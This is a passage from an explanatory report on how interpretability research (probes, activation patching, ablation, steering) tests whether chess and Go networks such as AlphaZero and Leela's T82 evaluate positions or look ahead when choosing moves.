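# Value and look-ahead inside chess and Go networks

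## How these networks choose moves, and what playing to win would mean inside one

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games far better than any human. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic training process sets these parameters. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 and trained it separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, and KataGo is an open-source Go program with a similar design. Given a position, each network proposes moves and estimates who will win.

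The programs clearly win games, but it is much less clear why the network proposes the moves it does. It may compute that one move gives a better chance of winning than another, and propose the better move for that reason. Or it may have learned many rules about what good moves look like, which training kept because they went along with winning. Either kind of network could play well, and a spectator might watch thousands of games without telling them apart. So researchers have measured what happens inside the networks between the position and the move. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of how the program's parts fit together, because the program as a whole does use expected results to pick its moves, but we can infer little from that about the network alone.

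### One network, two outputs

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as a single function:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The network, with parameters $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and outputs a vector $\mathbf{p}$ and a number $v$. The vector gives each move a probability, and the number estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Most of the computation happens in the shared layers, a long stack of processing steps that turns the position into a large array of numbers, the network's activations. Two small networks then take the output of the last shared layer. The policy head computes $\mathbf{p}$ from it, and the value head computes $v$. Running the whole network once on one position is called a forward pass.

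In AlphaZero, $v$ estimates the expected result of the game rather than the probability of winning, because chess has draws. A certain draw therefore gets the same value, 0, as an even chance of winning or losing. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, estimated the probability of winning, because it treated every game as a win or a loss. Leela's value head distinguishes a certain draw from an even chance by giving separate probabilities for win, draw and loss. The simplest way to combine these into one number, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, is to subtract the probability of a loss from that of a win. In what follows, "playing to win" includes playing for the best expected result.

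### The search around the network

A chess engine can choose a move from a single forward pass of its network by playing the move with the highest probability. Normally, though, it runs an external search called Monte Carlo tree search, which calls the network on many positions that might arise. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games. Each simulation starts at the position on the board and follows moves down a growing tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network runs once on that position. Its policy head gives probabilities for the available moves, and the program passes the value head's estimate back up the path, flipping its sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

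For every move $a$ in a position $s$ the program keeps three numbers: $P$, the probability from the policy head; $N$, the number of visits so far; and $Q$, the average of all the value estimates found below that move. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where the sum runs over all moves $b$ in the position and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much weight exploration gets. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

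To see how the rule works, suppose a position has just two legal moves, a queen check with $P = 0.85$ and a quiet rook move with $P = 0.15$. After 25 visits, 20 to the check and 5 to the rook move, the check averages $Q = 0.10$ and the rook move averages $Q = 0.30$. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 2$, the check scores about 0.50 and the rook move 0.55, so the next simulation goes to the rook move, even though the policy head gave the check a much higher probability. If the estimates below the rook move stay high, it will keep collecting visits and the engine will end up playing it. In this fairly literal sense, the external search chooses moves by expected result.

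### What training rewards

AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned from games against itself. Silver and colleagues trained the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the value head's estimate $v$ with the result $z$ of the game the position came from. The middle term is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of visits that the external search gave to each move. The last term only keeps the parameters from growing large. If the search in the example above ended with 600 of its 800 visits on the rook move and 200 on the check, training would push the policy head from 0.15 and 0.85 toward 0.75 and 0.25.

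No term in the training loss rewards the network for winning. The value head is trained to predict game results, while the policy head learns from them indirectly, by copying the visit counts of a search that the value head's estimates helped to steer. A policy head that copies these well will therefore tend to favour moves that lead to good results, but the loss does not depend on how it copies them. It could rebuild something like the search's comparison of results, or it could learn what much-visited moves usually look like. Because training allows either, finding out which it does requires experiments on the finished network.

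The wiring does not settle the question either. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which both heads compute from the activations of the last shared layer, and the policy head does not receive the value head's output. Networks in the Leela line keep the same separation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes Leela-type networks with three value heads, each of which builds its own summary of the position from the shared layers. In the standard engine, only the external search is built to combine move probabilities with estimated results.

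Leela Chess Zero lets a user play from the policy or the value output alone. Its `policyhead` search mode runs the network once and plays the most probable move, while `valuehead` tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position and plays the move that leads to the best one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of playing and assumes 20 legal moves in a typical position, so value-based play takes about 20 forward passes where policy-based play takes one. In `valuehead`, a loop outside the network compares the moves by expected result. Nobody built such a comparison into `policyhead`, so if there is one, the network learned it. How often the two modes pick the same move is a separate empirical question.

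A learned comparison is at least possible. The policy head does not receive the value head's output, but both heads use the same shared layers, and both parts of the loss shape those layers. Training therefore strongly favors layers that encode who is winning. Besides the game result, Monroe and Chalmers trained their network to predict the search's own estimate of the position, an average of the estimates over the next few moves, and the likely error of the network's estimate. These predictions all depend on information in the shared layers, which the policy head could also use but may not.

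### The networks that recur in this research

McGrath and colleagues studied a convolutional network, AlphaZero's original type and a kind first popular for images, which they trained for a million steps. Its shared part has 20 blocks, and each block outputs an 8 × 8 grid with 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations. A convolution updates each square from the squares next to it. Each block has two convolutions, so information travels at most two squares per block and takes four blocks to get from one corner to the opposite one. Monroe and Chalmers see this short range as a poor fit for chess, where a bishop attacks along a whole diagonal.

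Leela has since moved to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Most of the experiments on look-ahead study one of these, T82, which was the strongest network the Leela project officially supported when Jenner, Kapur and colleagues began the work reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). T82 treats the 64 squares as 64 tokens, as a language model treats words, and carries 768 numbers for each square through 15 layers. In every layer, 24 attention heads (unrelated to the policy and value heads) move information between squares. For each position, every attention head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much each square takes in from each other square, so any square can affect any other in a single layer.

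Each activation in T82 belongs to a particular square and layer, which is useful for interpretation. A researcher can examine, for example, what T82 represents about h4 after layer 10. The policy head keeps this structure and scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The value head instead compresses all 64 squares into one summary before it gives its three probabilities.

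Jenner and colleagues put T82 at 109 million parameters, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, gives about the same figure. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put it at about 95 million. The difference doesn't affect the findings. More importantly, the Leela project trained T82 on games and searches that an earlier network had produced, so T82's policy head imitates the visits of a search that used the earlier network's value head rather than its own. Jenner and colleagues adjusted their copy to work without the seven preceding positions that T82 normally takes as input, because they needed to alter positions and could not easily invent matching histories. The adjusted copy plays as well as the original.

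T82 is no longer the state of the art, so findings about it may not hold in detail for its successors. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes one of these, BT4. Leela has used transformer networks to beat Stockfish, the perennial champion among chess engines, in several computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues have since trained a 191-million-parameter network that is stronger than any Leela used in those wins.

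### Two candidate moves

This example uses two imaginary networks, much simpler than any real one, and a position with two moves worth considering. A rook can capture an undefended knight, or a pawn can advance.

The comparing network predicts a result of +0.40 after the capture and +0.10 after the pawn move. It multiplies each prediction by 5 to get a score, then turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, the standard formula for policy heads ($e$ raised to each score, divided by the sum of those powers). The pattern network scores moves without predicting their results. One rule adds 2.0 to the score of any capture of an undefended piece, and another adds 0.5 to the score of any pawn advance in the centre.

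| | Rook takes knight | Pawn advances |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing network: predicted result | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Comparing network: score | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pattern network: score | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the move, in both | 82% | 18% |

The two networks produce exactly the same outputs but compute them differently. In the comparing network, everything that affects the choice does so through one quantity, the predicted result, so any fact that lowers the prediction for a move also lowers its score. In the pattern network, each feature of the position affects the scores directly, without a common intermediate quantity.

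Changing the position can distinguish the two networks. Suppose taking the knight now allows checkmate. The comparing network, if its predictions are accurate, predicts −1 after the capture and gives that move a probability below 0.5%. The pattern network still takes the knight 82% of the time. This experiment would be easy if these two rules were the only possibilities. But a network with a hundred million parameters has room for a rule against captures that leave the king exposed, and for exceptions to that rule, and each addition makes its play harder to distinguish from the comparing network's. So evidence about play has to be combined with evidence about what happens inside the network.

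This report uses three tests to look for "playing to win" in a network's activations. An internal estimate of the chance of winning counts as a win-probability objective if the activations encode it, it is specific to each candidate move, and it steers the network's choice of move.

An estimate is encoded if it can be read from the network. A value head guarantees this for the estimate of the position as a whole. If the pattern network also had a value head, it might output +0.40 for the position, perhaps because undefended enemy pieces are a good sign. That estimate could be read from the network, but it would play no part in the choice of move.

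A prediction is move-specific if it differs between candidate moves. A single value of +0.40 for the position cannot favour the capture over the pawn move, so the network needs a separate number for each. Adding 0.2 to both of the comparing network's predictions raises the scores to 3.0 and 1.5 but leaves the probabilities at 82% and 18%.

A value estimate steers the network's choice if changing the estimate changes the chosen move as predicted. In the comparing network, lowering the estimate for the capture from +0.40 to 0, without changing the board, makes the pawn move the most likely choice, at 62%, a figure that one can calculate beforehand. In the pattern network, the same change to the value head's estimate does not change the move probabilities.

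The tests are deliberately demanding. A network could fail them and still play superbly, or pass them in some positions and fail them in others.

### Three views of what happens inside

One view is that the network's shared layers estimate how good the position is, and that its choice of move depends on this estimate. Much of the evidence comes from McGrath and colleagues, who found in AlphaZero's activations many of the concepts that humans and older engines use to judge a position. The full version of the view predicts that a win-probability objective exists and passes all three tests. A weaker version holds that the network evaluates the current position and that the policy head uses this estimate in some way. It predicts only that the estimate is encoded.

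A network looks ahead if, within one forward pass, it computes moves that might come later and these affect its choice of the present move. Jenner and colleagues argue that T82 does this in tactically difficult positions. Look-ahead and evaluation do not imply each other. A network might trace one forcing line, find checkmate at the end and raise the score of the first move, without representing a probability of winning anywhere. It might also judge the position after each candidate move without considering any reply. Internal search combines the two by looking ahead along several lines of play and comparing how good they are. This would require some measure of how good each line is, and an estimate of the game's result would be the natural one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether T82 compares lines.

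On the remaining view, the network applies heuristics, which are learned rules that tie a feature of the present position to a move or an evaluation without working out what follows. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. Since forks are often good, a network could learn to play them from their geometry alone. Jenner and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with this general architecture tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, as a large collection of heuristics would. This view is compatible with the network encoding an estimate of winning, which the value head needs anyway. It predicts that the estimate will either not be specific to particular moves or not affect which move the network chooses.

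No one of these has to be true of every position. A network might look ahead when there are captures and checks to calculate and rely on heuristics in quiet positions, and a set of heuristics might produce the evaluation. The disagreement is over a narrower question than the labels suggest, which is whether the network chooses a move by estimating the result of each candidate.

### Four ways to look inside

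Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. McGrath and colleagues mostly used the simplest kind, a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the activations of one layer and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are fitted on up to 100,000 positions. If the sum predicts, say, how safe the king is on positions not used in the fitting, that layer carries information about king safety in an easily readable form. The network may not use that information, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Without controls, one also cannot be sure that the probe didn't compute the quantity itself. Probes can help test whether a quantity is encoded. If trained on a separate estimate for each candidate move, they could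 also help test whether it is move-specific.

Activation patching tests which parts of a network's activations affect its choice of move. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then repeats the run on the original with one piece of the activations, such as those for a single square at a single layer, replaced by its counterpart from the altered run. If the preferred move loses much of its probability, that piece held something the choice depended on. Researchers usually report the loss in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$; a fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%. Patching shows where the relevant information is but not what it is, and it can only detect information that the alteration changed. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small alterations for each position and kept those that spoiled the best move for T82 but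 barely affected a far weaker network with 390,000 parameters. This focuses the method on whatever T82 detects and a weak player misses, which may include look-ahead, among other things.

In ablation, a researcher sets part of the network's computation to zero and measures how much worse the network performs. The part can be very small. Jenner and colleagues, for example, zeroed one of the 4,096 weights in an attention head's table. A large drop in performance suggests that the network relied on that part in that board position, but it may only mean that the network performs badly when a zero appears in an unusual place. A fair experiment therefore also ablates other parts and compares the drops. If performance doesn't drop, that is only weak evidence that the network didn't use the part, because another part may do the same job.

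In activation steering, the researcher finds a direction in activation space associated with some property of play, adds a multiple of it during the forward pass, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Sandmann and colleagues steered T82 along directions for concepts such as king safety. Any large enough change to the activations will change a network's output, so they compared the effect with that of random directions and counted the puzzles the network stopped solving as well as those it started solving. Of the four methods, this comes closest to the steering test, but success with a concept like king safety does not pass it. To pass, the direction would have to represent the predicted result of one particular move, and steering along it would have to make that move more or less likely by roughly the amount calculated beforehand, as it does in the comparing network.

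## The case that AlphaZero's network evaluates positions

AlphaZero's network must evaluate positions somewhere, because it has a value head. The case for evaluation is the stronger claim that judging who stands better is a large part of what the shared layers do, and that they do it using considerations a chess player would recognise, such as material, king safety and the freedom of the pieces. The policy head could then draw on this judgement. McGrath and colleagues released the main study in 2021 and published a revised version in 2022. One of them, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007.

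### Turning chess ideas into numbers

To look for a concept in a network, a researcher first needs a way to compute it. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. The simplest return 0 or 1. For example, the bishop-pair function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Other functions return a score on a continuous scale.

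McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine with a hand-written evaluation function that has separate terms for features such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and passed pawns. The king safety term, for instance, depends on the number and type of enemy pieces that attack squares around the king, and on the pawns that shelter it. The team used the terms for each player separately and as a difference between the players, in middlegame, endgame and mixed versions. Stockfish's total evaluation combines all the terms into one number, so it is the concept closest to "who stands better". The team also wrote 116 functions for more specific facts, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces or whether the opponent threatens mate in one.

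Stockfish's hand-written formula for king safety is only one way to measure it, so a low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a probe predicts the formula's output badly, the network may not represent king safety at all, or it may represent it but assess it differently than Stockfish's programmers did.

### A probe for every layer and every stage of training

For each concept $c$ and each layer $d$, the researchers fitted a probe by minimising

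$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{d}_{n}+b-c(\mathbf{z}^{0}_{n})\right)^{2}+\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_{1}+|b|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{0}_{n}$ stands for the input for position $n$, and $\mathbf{z}^{d}_{n}$ stands for the network's activations after block $d$. The first part is the average squared error of the probe. The second part adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a fraction of the 16,384 activations in a layer. This makes the probe less able to work out the concept by itself. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers turned the weighted sum into a probability first.

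They scored the probes on 30,000 positions that they had not used for fitting. For continuous concepts the score is

$$r^{2}=1-\frac{\sum_{m}\left(c_{m}-g_{m}\right)^{2}}{\sum_{m}\left(c_{m}-\bar{c}\right)^{2}}$$

where $g_m$ is the probe's prediction, $c_m$ the true value and $\bar{c}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75 the typical error is half as large as it would be from guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy, so that coin-tossing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

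All positions came from a fixed set of human games, so any change in the score must come from the network. Self-play games would have changed as AlphaZero improved, and a rising score might then have reflected easier positions.

The team repeated this for every block and for many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over depth and training time, and called this a what–when–where plot. Two edges of each plot serve as controls. At depth zero the probe reads the raw input, and at training step zero it reads a network with random parameters. As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere.

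### What the layers encode

The best single piece of evidence that AlphaZero's network encodes an evaluation is that a weighted sum of relatively few activations closely predicts Stockfish's total evaluation. This probe predicts poorly from the raw input or the untrained network. Its accuracy starts to climb after about 16,000 training steps and levels off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onward, it reaches an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks, halfway through the network's shared layers. AlphaZero had never seen Stockfish's evaluations or a human game, and its training loss did not reward agreement with either.

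Many other concepts follow the same pattern. Their probe scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rise steeply over the network's first blocks and level off around the tenth. Probes predict accurately whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen. Scores for a threatened mate in one keep rising through the whole network, perhaps because later blocks continue to process threats. Stockfish's overall score for threats and the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's only bishop are relatively hard to predict.

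The comparison with the raw input needs care, as material shows. Material is the total value of a player's pieces, with a pawn counted as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Probes can predict each player's material from any layer, including the raw input. They can predict the difference between the players only after training, and better from deeper layers. But the difference is a weighted count of the pieces on the board, so a linear probe that could use every square would recover it exactly from the input. The sparse probe fails there because it has too few weights, and succeeds in later layers because the trained network represents the difference in a few activations.

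The same is true of the total evaluation, which Stockfish computes from the board. No layer can contain information about the position that the input lacks. The rising scores measure how easily a simple probe can extract that information, as McGrath and colleagues interpret them. This is still good evidence that the network evaluates positions, because its processing makes the evaluation more accessible to later layers, including both heads.

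In well-trained networks, linear probes predict Stockfish's scores for threats and for imbalance (a term that compares the mix of pieces each side has) best from an early block, and their accuracy then falls sharply. Stockfish's material term also becomes harder to predict from the later blocks after 100,000 training steps. Early layers may compute these quantities so that later ones can combine them into something else, after which the network no longer needs to keep them in a simple form. The later layers may also still encode them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

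### Where the probe disagrees with Stockfish

The researchers also looked at the worst 0.05% of the total-evaluation probe's errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula counts the black queen as long as it is on the board. This works because Stockfish's search continues until such exchanges are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network needs to allow for the capture.

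The probe had learned to imitate Stockfish's score, and in these positions its errors were in the direction of what was about to happen. This suggests that the activations contain something closer to an expected result than to a count of what is on the board. These errors and the ability to predict a threatened mate are the first signs of look-ahead in this network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that training produced at least one move of look-ahead. However, a layer that encodes "the queen is capturable" as a feature of the present position would lead to the same errors without computing what follows the capture. The pattern also rests on a dozen positions, although the researchers did not search for it, since this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that they tried.

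### Rebuilding the value head's output from concepts

Knowing that a layer encodes king safety does not tell us whether king safety matters to the network's estimate of the result. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of regression, in which the value head's output is the thing to predict. They fitted

$$\hat{v}=\tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}+b\right)$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is a short list of concept values for the position. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, as the last step of the value head does. They chose the weights to minimise the average absolute difference between $\hat{v}$ and the value head's actual output $v$ on 100,000 positions, and did so separately for each checkpoint.

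In the first version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight for a pawn is 0.15 and the weight for a rook is five times that, an extra pawn in an otherwise level position gives a predicted result of about +0.15, and an extra rook about +0.64. The researchers divided all the weights by the pawn's and found that, after 128,000 training steps, they approached the conventional piece values given in beginners' chess books.

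The second version used six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The terms have different units, so McGrath and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed significantly from zero. By 2,000 steps, the weights for material and space were significant. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, about when probes began to detect these terms in the shared layers. Imbalance never had much weight. In the 2021 version of the study, material came first and space came late. The published version averages over three training runs, so its timings are more reliable.

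Before he saw the other results, Kramnik compared games between checkpoints and described a similar sequence. He thought that AlphaZero at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version at 32,000. That version misjudged attacks on the king and won only one of 100 games against the version at 64,000.

In these results, the value head's estimate goes up with extra material, a safer king and more active pieces, in proportions that change during training and end up close to human ones. But the regression only compares $v$ with concepts that Stockfish's code computes from the position. It does not involve the layers between the board and the estimate, so the network might reach the same estimates through features that merely tend to accompany king safety.

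It also gives no direct evidence about the policy head, because the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ do not appear in the equation. Replacing the trained policy head with one that picks moves at random would leave every weight the same. The pattern network of the previous section could have a value head exactly like AlphaZero's and still choose moves by its rules.

### Did the choice of moves follow the evaluation?

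The policy head changed at about the time the evaluation matured. For the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability almost evenly over the opening moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability of four standard replies to White's king's pawn opening (1. e4) rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that by then the network had the concepts it needed to recognise good openings.

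The timing fits the view that the policy head uses the evaluation, but it also has a simpler explanation. When the value head improves, the external search finds better moves, and the policy head learns to copy them. The two heads would then improve together even if no information about who is winning affected the policy head within a forward pass.

One of the opening experiments fits less comfortably with a policy head that weighs expected results. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black has two main replies on the third turn, a knight move and a small pawn move, which many strong players consider equally good. Four training runs of AlphaZero ended with these probabilities:

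| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one reply, but the preferred reply differs between runs. The comparing network of the previous section would produce probabilities of 92.8% and 2.0% only if the predicted results differed by about 0.77, which is far too large a gap for two moves that are almost equally good. A policy head could still be comparing results if it exaggerated small differences. Training would encourage this, because the external search gives most of its visits to a move that is only slightly better. So the table does not refute the evaluation view, but it does show that the move probabilities are not a direct measure of how good the moves are.

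McGrath and colleagues' evidence is strong on the first of the three tests. The network encodes an evaluation of the position on the board, both in its value head and well before it. They did not examine whether the evaluation is move-specific, because none of their probes had a separate target for each candidate move. The closest evidence came from a different analysis, in which the team broke each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. One pattern appeared to mark the squares the player could move to, and more strongly for better moves, such as capturing an undefended queen. This might be an early form of move-specific evaluation, or it might equally be a rule that favors capturing queens. The researchers interpreted the pattern by looking at examples, and they caution that such an interpretation needs quantitative checks and ideally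 an experiment that alters the input.

McGrath and colleagues did not alter the network's activations and observe the effect on its chosen move, so there is no evidence either way on steering. They write that their approach "can measure only a proximate correlation" between human concepts and the activations, not causation. They also explain why intervening is difficult. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen so that it can't be captured also exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

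### Directions that separate chosen lines from rejected ones

Looking only for human concepts could also miss part of AlphaZero's judgement, because it plays better than any human and may use concepts for which nobody has written a function. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), who included several of the earlier researchers, used AlphaZero's preferences to search for such concepts.

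They represent a concept as a direction in the activations, given by a vector $\mathbf{u}$ with as few nonzero entries as possible. To find one, they run the external search from a position and take the line of play that it prefers, along with a line that it rejected. They run the network on every position in both lines and record the activations, $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ for the position $t$ moves into the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$ for its counterpart in the rejected one. Then they solve

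$$\min\ \lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert_{1}\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ \mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}\quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

The solution is a direction along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step. A vector of zeros also meets this condition, so a working version needs a margin between the two scores. The researchers add further rejected lines that branch off a move or two later, which narrows the possible directions. They also solve the problem with the inequality reversed to find things that the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

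Pairs of nearly equal lines would yield only noise. In the longer first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report requiring the lines to differ by at least 0.20 in estimated value, by 10% in visits, or both. They used 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games in which the finished network and a slightly weaker checkpoint preferred different moves, so whatever separated the lines was likely to be something AlphaZero had learned late.

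The vector separates good continuations from bad ones using the network's activations, but the network evaluates each position in a line in a separate forward pass, after the search has already made the moves. The vector therefore measures a property of the position the network is given. This does not show that the network, given only the position before the choice, represents a separate value for each line. The external search compares the lines. The inequalities could also hold because the preferred lines usually have higher estimated values, so a direction that only encoded who is winning would tend to separate them too.

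### Which concepts survived, and what grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept vector could be taught to a weaker network, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For each vector, they collected positions that fitted it, called prototypes, and trained a "student" on some of them. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. If the vector represented something general, this training should improve the student's moves on the other prototypes more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games would.

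The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters.

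Four of the world's best players (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

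| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles gives an idea of what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked a pawn move in front of Black's king, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and then stands better if the black pawn has moved but is lost if it hasn't. An evaluation that distinguishes these cases must go well beyond counting pieces, but here the evaluation comes from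 the whole program, including its search, rather than the network alone.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had four players with about a dozen puzzles each, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though they think players this strong do so anyway. Testing the players on puzzles from concepts they had not studied would help to show whether they learned the concepts or just this habit. If they did learn the concepts, that supports the idea that the vectors represent something real and general in AlphaZero's play, but it is not evidence about how the policy head chooses a move.

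### Turning a concept up

The 2023 version also contains two results about the policy head. Schut and colleagues checked their method by using it to find vectors for known concepts, including Stockfish's terms, in the last shared layer and in both heads. They took pairs of new positions, one of which scored high on the concept, and counted how often the vector ranked that position higher. A random direction would be right about half the time.

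| Stockfish term (difference between players) | Last shared layer | First layer of value head | First layer of policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total evaluation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mobility | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Material | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| King safety | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Threats | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

These figures are coarse, and a separately listed total score is only 0.6 in the policy head. Still, they suggest that information about which side is better reaches the policy head. This is less significant than it sounds, because the policy head's first layer is as wide as the shared layer below it and so does not have to discard any information.

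The second result is the only one in either study that comes from changing the activations. The researchers added a concept vector during the forward pass and looked at the policy head's favourite move:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}+\alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}\,\mathbf{u}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to move away from the original activations $\mathbf{z}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the added vector. The test puzzles came from a public collection grouped by strategic theme, such as open files or knight outposts, with 100 positions per theme. Amplifying a theme's vector could raise the share of that theme's puzzles the policy head solved, and the vectors that had ranked new positions most accurately gave the largest gains. Too strong a change lowered the share solved. In trial runs on two themes, when the change was made in the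 policy head's first layer, the share fell from 59.4% at $\beta = 0.01$ to 40.3% at $\beta = 2$.

So concepts in the activations can affect the choice of move, which no probe could have shown. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the concept, because with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the formula shrinks the original activations by a tenth and adds a vector only a thousandth of their length. Using random vectors in the same formula would show the effect of the shrinking alone. Success with a theme such as open files also does not pass the steering test, because a policy head made up of separate rules, one of which favours rooks on open files, would respond in the same way as one that compares how the game is likely to end after each move.

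## The case that Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead

Studies of AlphaZero mostly concern what its network encodes about the current position. Jenner and colleagues asked whether T82, the Leela network, also computes future moves, and whether its choice of move depends on them. They had some reason to think it does. A bot on the chess site Lichess that plays from the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network, without external search, is rated above 2600, far higher than most amateurs. Humans that strong calculate ahead, and so do hand-written engines. But strong play could also come from heuristics, so the researchers looked for future moves in the network's activations.

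### A knight sacrifice and a rook mate

In the paper's main example, White's only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king in the corner on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn in front of the king. This opens the file along the edge of the board, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, the 1st and 2nd moves land on g6, and the 3rd lands on h4.

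If you look only at the first move, White gives away a knight for nothing. A network that looks ahead would represent the rook's move to h4 and score the knight move higher because of it. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers store future moves where the policy head reads present ones, on the squares where a move starts and lands. If so, information about the mate should be at d4 or h4.

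### Finding puzzles that need calculation

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage. Lichess also supplies the principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve from the look of the position, so solving them is weak evidence of look-ahead.

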